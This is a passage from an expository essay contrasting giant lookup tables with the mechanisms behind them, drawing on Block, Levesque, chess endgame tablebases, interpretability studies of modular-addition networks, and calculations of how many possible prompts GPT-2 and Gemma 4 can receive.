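In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque gives an example in which both a table and an alternative to it are easy to describe. He was responding to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who doesn't know Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Levesque replaces conversation with arithmetic. A person who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to return the sum of each list.

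Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number in the list to choose the chapter, the second to choose the section, and so on through the list, then copies out the sum printed at the end. They get every answer right without doing any addition. But the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. A smaller version with 10²⁰ entries, which he considered the limit of what anyone could build, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer to a randomly chosen list.

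Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a table with the sums of all pairs of single digits, which has 100 entries, and four short procedures:

- The first looks up the sum of two digits.
- The second uses the first to add a digit to a three-digit number.
- The third uses the second to add up a column of twenty digits, plus anything carried over from the previous column.
- The fourth applies the third to each column from right to left and writes down the answer.

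For example, to add 7 to 058, a person following the second procedure looks up 7 + 8 and gets 15. They keep the 5 and look up 1 + 5, which gives 06. Then they look up 0 + 0 for the first digit, and the result is 065. They don't need to know that these marks stand for numbers. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes Book B has still learned to add, because most of us learned to add in much the same way.

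The two books give the same answer for all 10²⁰⁰ lists, so we could not tell from a complete table of answers which book was in the room. But if the person answers a few randomly chosen lists correctly, we can be almost certain that they aren't using Book A or any partial copy of it that could exist.

It doesn't follow that they are using Book B. They could be adding the numbers in pairs, starting with the leftmost column, or phoning someone for the answer. Levesque recognizes this problem, asks whether some more devious method could produce the sums without addition, and concludes that even this simple behaviour requires the appropriate mental qualities. The inference is safer for ruling out full memorization than for identifying what the person is doing instead.

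The same reasoning applies to a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion different inputs of exactly three tokens. A model with hundreds of billions of weights has far fewer weights than that, so it can't store a separate answer for each input. It could still have memorized many passages and use some general procedure for the rest. A mechanism can use a lookup table for part of its work, as Book B does for single-digit sums.

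### Does the table really lack intelligence?

Other critics accept the imaginary machine but dispute what Block says about it. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is not intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal processes. If so, the machine supports a version of behaviourism, and for the purposes of psychology there may, in Wittgenstein's phrase, "be chaos inside". This is an objection to Block's conclusion about intelligence, but it could also make his machine unsuitable for illustrating the narrower point, since if the machine behaves differently from a person, the two don't share a table. Levesque's two books would still illustrate that point, because they give the same answer for every list.

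McDermott disputes premise 3. He thinks we must leave open the possibility that cognitive science will produce a computer model of the human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its answers in advance. For example, they could replace a routine that multiplies two whole numbers from 1 to 100 with a table of 10,000 products. In the same way, an automatic procedure could in principle turn a model of a mind into a giant table, without programmers having to make up clever replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original model with mental states, we should credit the optimized version with them too. In his view, people dismiss the table because they look only at the simple program that searches it, when they should compare a person with the whole system.

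McDermott's story weakens Block's claim that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, because no programmer in it thought of the replies. But the conversion to a table keeps the outputs and discards the steps that led to them, so anyone who thinks intelligence depends on those steps can say the conversion destroyed it. McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent, which seems fair. His argument doesn't challenge the narrower point that two systems can have the same outputs and different mechanisms, and the conversion even provides a way to build such a pair.

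Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where the contents of such a table would come from in his 2008 essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* ("GLUT" means "giant lookup table"), which is about consciousness rather than intelligence. He notes that a table for conversations of twenty remarks, each with ten words from a basic vocabulary of 850, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. Almost every way of filling in the table would produce gibberish, so a table that produces sensible statements about having an inner life needs an explanation.

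The obvious explanation for the table's entries is that someone calculated them from a detailed description of a human brain. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness without being conscious because a conscious person is speaking at the other end. If someone instead picked the right table out of a vast bin of random ones, whatever guided the choice would be the source of the table's talk about consciousness. If the right table came out by pure chance, Yudkowsky thinks it would not be conscious.

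On intelligence, this comes close to Block's view that the machine passes on what its makers put into it, although Block thought the table's history made no difference to whether the machine was intelligent. It also means that sensible behaviour is evidence about where the behaviour came from, even when we can't work out from it what is inside the box. If a box gives correct sums for thousands of random lists, some process that can add almost certainly contributed to its answers. That process could be running inside the box now, or could have finished years ago, with only its results stored in the box.

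## What a complete table leaves unexplained

Chess players have had complete tables for parts of their game since the 1970s. An *endgame tablebase* lists every legal position with a given small set of pieces and the result of each if neither side makes a mistake. Players can look up answers that nobody knew before but often can't work out why those answers are right.

### How to build a table of chess endgames

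A program builds the table backwards from finished games. For a king and queen against a lone king, it first lists the positions. Many positions are rotations or reflections of each other, so the program needs to place the lone king on only 10 of the 64 squares. At most 60 squares then remain for the other king and 62 for the queen. That makes 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, of which several hundred are illegal or duplicates. The program treats each arrangement twice, once for each side to move. If White has the queen, it then follows these steps:

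1. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Mark every position in which White can give checkmate in one move.
3. Mark every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a position from step 2.
4. Mark every position in which White can move to a position from step 3, and continue in the same way until no new positions turn up.

Every unmarked position is a draw. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the three-piece tables before it can build the four-piece ones. A second program then checks that the rows agree with each other. For example, if White can force mate in three turns, counting both players' turns, the row for the position after White's best move must give mate in two.

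| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Disk space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38 quadrillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

The disk sizes are for Syzygy, a set of tables that many chess programs use. Nobody has finished the eight-piece tables yet.

The tables have corrected some old beliefs. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling described a set-up that they thought would let a knight hold out against two bishops. Tablebases show that the bishops generally win, although checkmate can take up to 78 moves. In 1991, Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position that White wins in 262 moves. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves.

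Nobody could explain these very long wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does. Strong players can also miss much shorter wins. In 1977, the grandmaster Walter Browne played with a queen against a computer that had a rook and used Ken Thompson's tablebase to defend. With perfect play, the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate, but Browne failed to do it in 50. He studied the endgame, tried again and won the rook on his fiftieth move.

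Donald Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh, argued that a table can be entirely correct and still be unusable by people. A person can't memorize millions of positions or calculate dozens of moves ahead. Michie used the phrase "human window" for the range between these extremes, where a method needs little enough memory and calculation for a person to follow it. He was concerned about machines that people have to supervise, because a supervisor who can't follow a machine's reasoning can't judge when to overrule it.

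People can sometimes make sense of part of a table. John Nunn, an English chess grandmaster, used tablebases to write three books on endgames, drawing out rules that a player could learn. Analysts search for positions of *mutual zugzwang*, in which whoever has to move is worse off for it. In a 2001 composition by Harold van der Heijden, White's king must go to b4 because the neighbouring square, b5, loses. The table's row for this position gives the right move but not the reason, which is a mutual zugzwang that can arise three moves later. To find it, someone has to compare several rows and notice what connects them.

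### Three accounts of understanding

It isn't obvious what these players still lack when they have the tables. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of understanding, and a complete table comes closer to providing understanding on some accounts than on others.

One account is that to understand something is to grasp why it happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a version of this, in which a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. A tablebase does contain an answer to the question of why White wins. For each of Black's moves, White has a reply that leads to another winning position, and this continues until checkmate. For a win in two moves, a person can check every branch and see why it works. For a win in 549 moves the answer is just as accurate, but nobody can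 grasp it. (The length of a proof can serve as a measure of understanding, as "Covering every input without listing it" explains.)

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should tell us what would have happened if things had been different. A complete table does this well when the difference is in the input. If we want to know what would happen with the knight one square further left, we look at another row. But the table doesn't show what would happen if the rules changed, for example if stalemate counted as a win. Someone who knows how the program built the table could change the rule and run the program again.

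A third account, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, links understanding to compression. We understand a series of observations if we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. For an ideal pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of its positions over time. A plain table fails this test because it only lists the observations.

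Compression alone isn't enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file generally doesn't help us understand a document better than the original does. The seven-piece Syzygy chess tables, for example, take up about a third of a bit per position, which is less than it would take to write "win", "draw" or "loss" separately for each one. The compression software must therefore exploit a lot of regularity in the results, but this doesn't help players understand the positions any better.

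The forum post *An Analogy for Interpretability* gives an even shorter description of a much larger table. It describes in one paragraph a program that would play chess perfectly by working backwards through every possible game. The program is too slow to run. Almost anyone could understand the paragraph but would still be unable to see why the program made a particular move. A commenter replied that the table of all its moves has low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A reply to that comment said the post's point was that a short description doesn't guarantee understanding. The table has a short description only if the program has a simple rule for choosing between equally good moves. If it chose at random, the description would have to include every random choice.

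Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer the zip file example by saying that explanations are the compressions that facilitate understanding. This is probably true, but it relies on the idea of understanding, which it was supposed to explain. Michie's window avoids this circularity because it is defined by limits on memory and calculation. His window also implies that the same description could explain a table to one reader and be useless to another.

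### Addition on a circle

With small neural networks, researchers can have both the complete table and the weights, so they can see what they learn from the weights that the table doesn't show. A popular task is *modular addition*, which is like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Addition modulo 113 uses a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112.

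Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small *transformer* on this task. Transformers are the usual type of network for language models, but this one had only one layer. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The researchers used 30% of them, about 3,830, for training and tested the network on the others. It soon got every training pair right and most of the others wrong, which suggests it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

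A correct table for this task tells us nothing about how the network adds, since anyone who can add could have written the table in advance. The researchers worked out the method from the weights and from the values of the neurons (the network's intermediate results). It has four steps:

1. Place both numbers, a and b, on a circle. At *frequency* k, each number is k/113 of a full turn further round than the one before.
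2. Combine the two positions to get the position of a + b, using rules from trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113. The score is 1 if c is the correct answer and lower otherwise.
4. Repeat this for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

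One frequency would be enough if the network's arithmetic were exact, but the margin between right and wrong answers would be tiny. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5, so small arithmetic errors no longer matter.

To check this account, the researchers changed the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its *loss*, a measure of error, by 70%. The formula in step 3, with suitable weights for the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The fit was looser for individual neurons. A single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons studied, and the account describes the other 79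 less well.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's mechanism changed long before its results did. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the average loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the others, but removing the five frequencies hurt the network's performance on the training pairs more and more. So the network was gradually switching from memorized answers to trigonometry on pairs it already got right, and checking only its answers to those pairs would have shown no change.

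### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks do modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59, which has 3,481 possible pairs. One had the usual *attention* mechanism, which controls how much the network draws on each token. In the other, the amount was fixed. Both kinds learned to add correctly. The first used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and the second used a method that nobody had described before. Zhong and colleagues call these methods the Clock and the Pizza, respectively.

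The Pizza method also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the line through the centre that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoints for 11 and 2, and for 5 and 8, lie on the same line, because all these pairs add up to 1 modulo 12. Every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by checking which line the midpoint is closest to, that is, which slice of the pizza it falls in.

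This method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are different. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

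The Clock and Pizza networks have the same table if it records only the final answers, but different tables if it also records the score for each possible answer. The Clock method gives the correct answer a score of 1 on each circle, whatever the input numbers a and b are. The Pizza method gives it |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock, this is 1 for two equal numbers, about 0.71 for numbers three hours apart and 0 for numbers six hours apart.

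Zhong and colleagues used this pattern to tell the methods apart. They measured how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. A more detailed table can therefore contain evidence about the mechanism, but a researcher has to know what pattern to look for. Adding a final step to the network that outputs only the highest-scoring answer would remove this evidence from the table.

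Most of the networks in these experiments may have used neither method in a recognizable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on the test pairs arranged the numbers in circles, by the researchers' strict criterion. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail but left to later work.

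The Pizza does not seem to be a quirk of one experiment, because *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also found it. But whether it is a different algorithm from the Clock depends on how we describe the two. Both put numbers on circles and give the highest score to a + b. The title of *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) announces a single algorithm at a more abstract level. The Clock and the Pizza could both be versions of that algorithm and still differ in the ways that Zhong and colleagues measured.

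### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so the picture produced by running it on every pixel is its complete table.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software then made random changes to the networks that generated the parents to produce the next 15. Users didn't need to have a particular picture in mind. The researchers gave the second network the same layout of neurons and random starting weights, then trained it to copy the skull. They used *gradient descent*, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that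 reduces the error.

Each neuron also has a value for every pixel, so the researchers could draw a picture of what each one computes. In the bred network, the left and right halves of these pictures match from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are disorganized patchworks, and the two halves don't match until the output layer, after 12 layers.

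The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. Changes to the trained network distorted the image in meaningless ways. The published examples show both networks at their best, but the researchers say these examples are typical and have released the full set. They found similar differences with two other Picbreeder images.

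The bred network's orderly responses may partly result from how it was made. Picbreeder's users chose among altered copies for many generations, which would have favoured networks that changed in ways people liked. Whatever the cause, the skull doesn't show which network drew it or how that network will respond when its weights change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes more generally how two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still respond differently to intervention.

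Kumar and colleagues suspect that conventional training produces similar disorder in large language models, but their evidence for this is much weaker. For example, GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. A complete table would show this problem because it would include the wrong answers. But a newer model could get every such sum right and still use separate mechanisms for different objects, and a table of its answers would not show that.

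### How many explanations fit one network

The XOR example in the first section showed that more than one account of a network's mechanism can fit the same weights. To find out how many, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that connect its inputs to its output, and found 85 that gave the same output as the whole network on all four inputs. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as AND and OR, whose results matched the neurons' values at every step. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total for a network with a four-row table.

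They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. To test whether the network used a given algorithm, they ran the network on one input, replaced the values of certain neurons with their values for another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each with several different groups of neurons.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a similar case with a less trivial network. Two research teams published explanations of it that both seemed valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other.

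The weights settle many questions about the mechanism that the table leaves open, such as what the network would return if we set a certain weight to zero. If two explanations give the same answers to all questions of this kind, it may not matter which one we use. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar pragmatic view, on which explanations only have to help people predict or control the network. XOR may also be an unusually permissive case, since an explanation has to fit only four inputs, and a wrong one would have more chances to fail in a network with thousands of inputs.

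### Whether the outputs are right

A table of a model's outputs also doesn't show which of them are correct. Software testers call any means of determining the correct output an *oracle*, and the *oracle problem* is that they often don't have one. Researchers who study modular addition don't have this problem, because they can compute all 12,769 sums by ordinary arithmetic.

Chess tablebases avoid the problem because programs derive the entries from the rules of chess, so the entries are correct if the program has no bugs. A table made by running a chess-playing model on every position would show only which moves the model chooses, including its blunders.

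Even a tablebase is correct only by a particular standard. Some tables ignore the rule that a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a position they list as a win may be a draw in a tournament. Some tables also count the moves to checkmate, while others count the moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. In one position, the first kind gives a check that leads to mate on the second move, while the second kind gives the capture of a rook, which delays mate until the third.

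There is often no accepted standard for judging a language model's replies. If a table contained a model's reply to every request for advice about a family quarrel, sensible people would disagree about which replies were good, and nobody could read them all. If testers had the right reply for every input, they would have a better table than the model's and could use that instead.

Testers can find some errors by checking whether rows are consistent. For example, a network that adds should give the same answer for 5 + 9 as for 9 + 5. But a network that always gave a sum one too high would pass this check on all 12,769 pairs. Comparing the tables of two versions of a model shows where they disagree, but not which version is right.

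Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "oracle" in its older sense of a source of prophecies. They argue that if a model gives predictions without explanations, we can believe it only for outside reasons, such as its track record. If we also know how it reached a prediction, we can judge the reasoning itself. A complete table would record every prediction the model makes, but it wouldn't show whether those predictions come true, because that depends on the world.

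### What a search of the table can settle

For many purposes, someone who cares only about what a model does wouldn't need to know its mechanism if they had a complete table. They could answer any question about its behaviour by searching the table, even if nobody understood the model. For example, they could search for instructions for making a nerve agent without a theory of chemistry or of neural networks, as long as they had a way to recognize the instructions.

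We could also use a complete table to calculate frequencies, such as how often a model refuses a request. To predict how often users will see a refusal, we would also need to know how often they send each input. A search can even reveal facts that no theory had predicted, as it did for the chess endgame of two bishops against a knight.

We cannot use a complete table to work out what happens when the model changes. Suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. Network A has weights 1 and 1, and network B has weights 2 and 0.5. Both return every input unchanged, so their tables are identical.

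Suppose we train both networks to return 2 when the input is 1. Both currently return 1, so the error is 1. In one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, each weight increases by 0.1 times the error times the other weight. In network A, both weights become 1.1, and the output becomes 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. In network B, the weights become 2.05 and 0.7, and the output becomes 1.435. The last row shows what happens if we instead damage the original networks by subtracting 0.1 from the second weight.

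| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Output for input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after one training step | 1.21 | 1.435 |
| Output after damage to the second weight | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Two models with the same table can respond differently to the same training or the same damage. This matters because companies often train a finished model further for a new purpose, or round its weights to fewer digits to save memory. They can't learn from the original table how the changed model will behave, so they would have to make a new table.

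We could get around this by treating the weights as part of the input, with a row for every combination of weights and ordinary input. That table would cover any damage to the model, and we could also use it to calculate the effect of training. But it would be enormously larger than the table for one model, because it would describe every network with that layout, most of which nobody will ever use.

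Searching the table also can't answer some questions about why a model makes its decisions. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and its inputs include the applicant's name and postcode. We could compare rows to find out whether a different postcode would have changed the decision, which may be all that a rejected applicant wants to know. But the model might estimate the applicant's ethnicity from the name and postcode and use that estimate, or it might store a separate adjustment for each combination of name and postcode. Both methods could give exactly the same decisions. A regulator with data on applicants' ethnicity could use the table to check whether the decisions disadvantage one ethnic group, but would have to look inside the model to find out whether it estimates ethnicity.

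## How large the table is

A language model's complete table has one row for every prompt the model can receive, so its size is the number of possible prompts. That number depends only on how many tokens are in the vocabulary and how many fit in the context window.

### Counting prompts

Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens. Then there are V prompts of one token. Each of them can continue with any of the V tokens, which makes V × V prompts of two tokens, and so on. In general,

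number of prompts with exactly n tokens = Vⁿ.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a good first example because its figures are public and small by today's standards. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Suppose we can run it a million times a second. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so at best a few current AI chips might reach that speed.

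| Tokens in the prompt | Number of prompts | Time to run them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50,257 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 10 billion years |

Running every one-token prompt takes so little compute that researchers do go through whole vocabularies, as "How language models are tested" describes. Testing every two-token prompt is also feasible, although the results take up a lot of space. For each prompt, GPT-2 outputs 50,257 probabilities, which take up about 100 kilobytes at two bytes each. The two-token table would therefore fill about 250 terabytes, and the three-token table about 13 million terabytes. If we kept only the most likely next token for each prompt, the two-token table would shrink to 5 gigabytes and fit on a phone.

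For the full window, n is 1,024. Since 50,257 is about 10^4.7012, the number of prompts of that length is about 10^(4.7012 × 1,024), or 10^4814. Including all shorter prompts adds only about 0.002% to the total, because there are 50,257 times as many prompts of 1,024 tokens as of 1,023.

Some rows of the table can't be reached by typing text into GPT-2. The software always splits the same text in the same way, so typing never produces a sequence that spells out a common word letter by letter, although anyone with the weights can feed that sequence to the model directly. Leaving out such sequences makes little difference to the table's size. If we count only 10,000 tokens that are whole words and let them follow each other in any order, there are still 10,000¹⁰²⁴ = 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ prompts of 1,024 tokens.

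Newer models have larger vocabularies and much longer windows. Google DeepMind's model card for the 2026 model *Gemma 4 31B* lists a vocabulary of 262K tokens and a window of 256K. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*, the documentation for a smaller model in the same family, gives the exact window as 262,144 tokens. At a million runs a second, testing all two-token prompts would take 19 hours, and testing all three-token prompts would take 570 years. The full window allows about 10 to the power 1,420,000 prompts, each of which needs its own row in the table. Writing out just the number of rows would take more than 400 pages at 3,000 digits a page.

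This count covers only text, but Gemma 4 also accepts pictures. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, each with 256 possible levels. The same formula gives 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of that size, or about 10 to the power 72,000, and most photographs have far more pixels.

### Where trying everything works

Some useful programs have few enough inputs to test them all. Computers often store a number in 32 bits, a format called *single precision*. There are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 ways to fill 32 bits, which is less than twice the number of two-token prompts for GPT-2. A tester can try every input to a function that takes one such number, such as a square-root routine, by counting from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and using the bits of each count as the input.

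Programmers routinely test code on every single-precision value. The *thorough test* in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programs, checks the conversion between numbers and decimal text for all of them. According to a comment in the test code of Rust, a programming language, testing every bit pattern takes about an hour. A programmer's note in *float test.cc*, from the command-line program Oil Shell, reports 12 minutes for such a test without dividing the work among the computer's processors.

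According to the comment in the Rust code, the same test is infeasible for any larger format. The usual larger format is *double precision*, which has 64 bits and 2³² times as many values. A test that takes an hour in single precision would therefore take 2³² hours, or about 490,000 years. For a simple function, though, a computer that can check a billion values a second would finish in 585 years, and 1,000 such computers could finish in seven months.

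A program that multiplies two double-precision numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The same 1,000 computers would need about 10¹⁹ years to test them all, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe. Dijkstra's multiplier had only 2⁵⁴ inputs because its numbers were 27 bits long. Two double-precision numbers take up 16 bytes, as much space as 16 typed letters, so even a program with a short input can be impossible to test exhaustively.

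### What the universe could have computed

Nobody can build a computer that tries 2¹²⁸ inputs in a reasonable time, but that doesn't make the task physically impossible. To find out where physics sets a limit, we can use an estimate from Seth Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, of how many operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. An operation here is a single elementary step, such as changing a 0 to a 1. The calculation goes roughly like this:

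1. Changing a physical system from one distinct state to another takes a minimum amount of time, and more energy makes this time shorter. A system with energy E can perform at most about E/ħ operations a second, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.
2. The universe contains about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms of matter per cubic metre, or roughly one hydrogen atom. Over the whole observable volume, Einstein's E = mc² gives an energy of about 10⁶⁸ joules.
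3. Dividing this by ħ gives about 10¹⁰² operations a second.
4. The universe is more than 10¹⁰ years old, which is at least 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is about 10¹²⁰ operations.

Lloyd leaves out factors such as 2π, and says that including them all would raise the total to 10¹²³. By his generous estimate, all the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations by 2002.

GPT-2 has about 10^117.5 possible prompts of 25 tokens and 10^122.2 of 26. If the whole universe had been a computer from the start, and each run of GPT-2 took only one operation, it could not have finished the 26-token prompts. A run actually takes billions of operations, so it could not have finished even the 24-token prompts. With the higher total of 10^123 operations, and one operation per run, it could have finished the 26-token prompts but not the 27-token ones. Gemma 4 has a larger vocabulary, so even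 at one operation per run, the universe could not have finished its 23-token prompts.

A text of 23 or 26 tokens is short. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that, with the tokenizers of two newer model families, the average token length in a document ranged from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes. An English letter takes one byte, so 26 tokens would be about 60 to 140 characters long. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) measured 1.6 tokens per English word with the tokenizer of Gemma 3, the generation before Gemma 4. If Gemma 4 uses about as many, 23 tokens are about 14 words.

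Storage runs out sooner. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. GPT-2 has more possible prompts than that once they reach 20 tokens, so the table could not store even one bit per row. The estimate rises to 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information, which depends on physics that nobody has fully worked out. Shieber used a similar storage argument to get his limit of 27 seconds of conversation.

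Waiting longer would not help much either. In Lloyd's formula, the number of operations the universe could have performed grows with the square of its age, so a universe ten times as old could have performed 100 times as many. For GPT-2, that would increase the input length we could test exhaustively by less than half a token.

### Why the kind of growth matters

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that differences of this size matter to philosophy as well as engineering. On this view, the table's size matters to philosophers even though the table is finite and exists in the logical sense. Aaronson's subject, complexity theory, studies how the resources needed for a task grow with its size, n. Growth is *polynomial* if it is no faster than a power of n, such as n² or n³, and *exponential* if the resources multiply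 by a fixed factor each time n goes up by one, as in 2ⁿ.

The amount of computation in one run of a transformer grows polynomially with the length of the prompt. Doubling the length multiplies the computation by at most about four, because attention compares pairs of tokens. The number of rows in the table grows exponentially, so doubling the length squares the number of rows.

For Aaronson, the gap between polynomial and exponential falls between two more familiar gaps and avoids the problems of both. The gap between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on technology to have much philosophical interest, because next year's computer may close it. The gap between finite and infinite doesn't depend on technology, but it ignores differences we care about, such as the one between checking a solution and finding it.

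Aaronson gives an example about what it means to know a number. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also picks out exactly one number, and we could easily write a program that would be certain to find it eventually, but nobody would accept the phrase as a new record. Aaronson suggests this is because we can write out the digits of the first number in a number of steps proportional to its length, but we know of no similarly efficient method that is guaranteed to produce the second.

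We can compute GPT-2's row in the table for any particular prompt in a fraction of a second. The description "the first prompt in alphabetical order that makes the model explain how to build a bomb" may also pick out exactly one row. A short program would eventually find that row or establish that there isn't one. But nobody knows which row it is, and although the complete table determines the answer, it gives us no practical way to learn it.

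Aaronson also uses a lookup table in an argument about whether computers can think. The physicist Roger Penrose had claimed that human mathematicians can do something that no computer program can. Aaronson supposes that two people would exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A table with a response to every possible exchange up to that length would not fit in the universe, but it would be finite, and a program can in principle contain any finite table. So some program could, in principle, pass the Turing Test. People who think that computers can't pass have to claim instead that every program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

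Those resources could be time, memory or the length of the program. A table needs very little time; only its memory requirement is exponential. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that with enough memory we can reduce the computing to a minimum. In a sorted table of 10⁴⁸¹⁴ rows, for example, we could find any row in about 16,000 comparisons, because each comparison rules out half of the remaining rows.

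In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence that every successful program must be exponentially wasteful, and little hope of proving it with the mathematics of the time even if it were true. Today's chatbots are strong evidence against this claim, at least for typed conversation. They reply sensibly to very long messages using hundreds of billions of weights, while the number of rows in a table for the same messages would have more than a million digits.

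Aaronson is more cautious about consciousness. Some philosophers hold that a giant table would not understand its replies, but that a compact program with the same replies would, because it would need something like concepts and reasoning to be so compact. If they are right, whether a system has a mind depends on whether its size is polynomial or exponential. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting but does not endorse it.

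The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth doesn't always separate practical methods from impractical ones, as Aaronson acknowledges. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but for n = 1,024 the first takes barely more than one step and the second takes about 10³⁰¹⁰³. He argues that such cases are rare in practice. We don't have to rely on that here, because we have calculated the size of the table directly, and the base of its exponential is 50,257.

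### Counting only realistic inputs

Almost all of the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts are gibberish, and Olah was once "quite invested" in a version of the idea that we only need the rows for inputs people might really send. He came to think that these realistic inputs, though far fewer, still vary in a great many ways. For example, we can turn any natural image into another one by letting some object enter the picture from any side.

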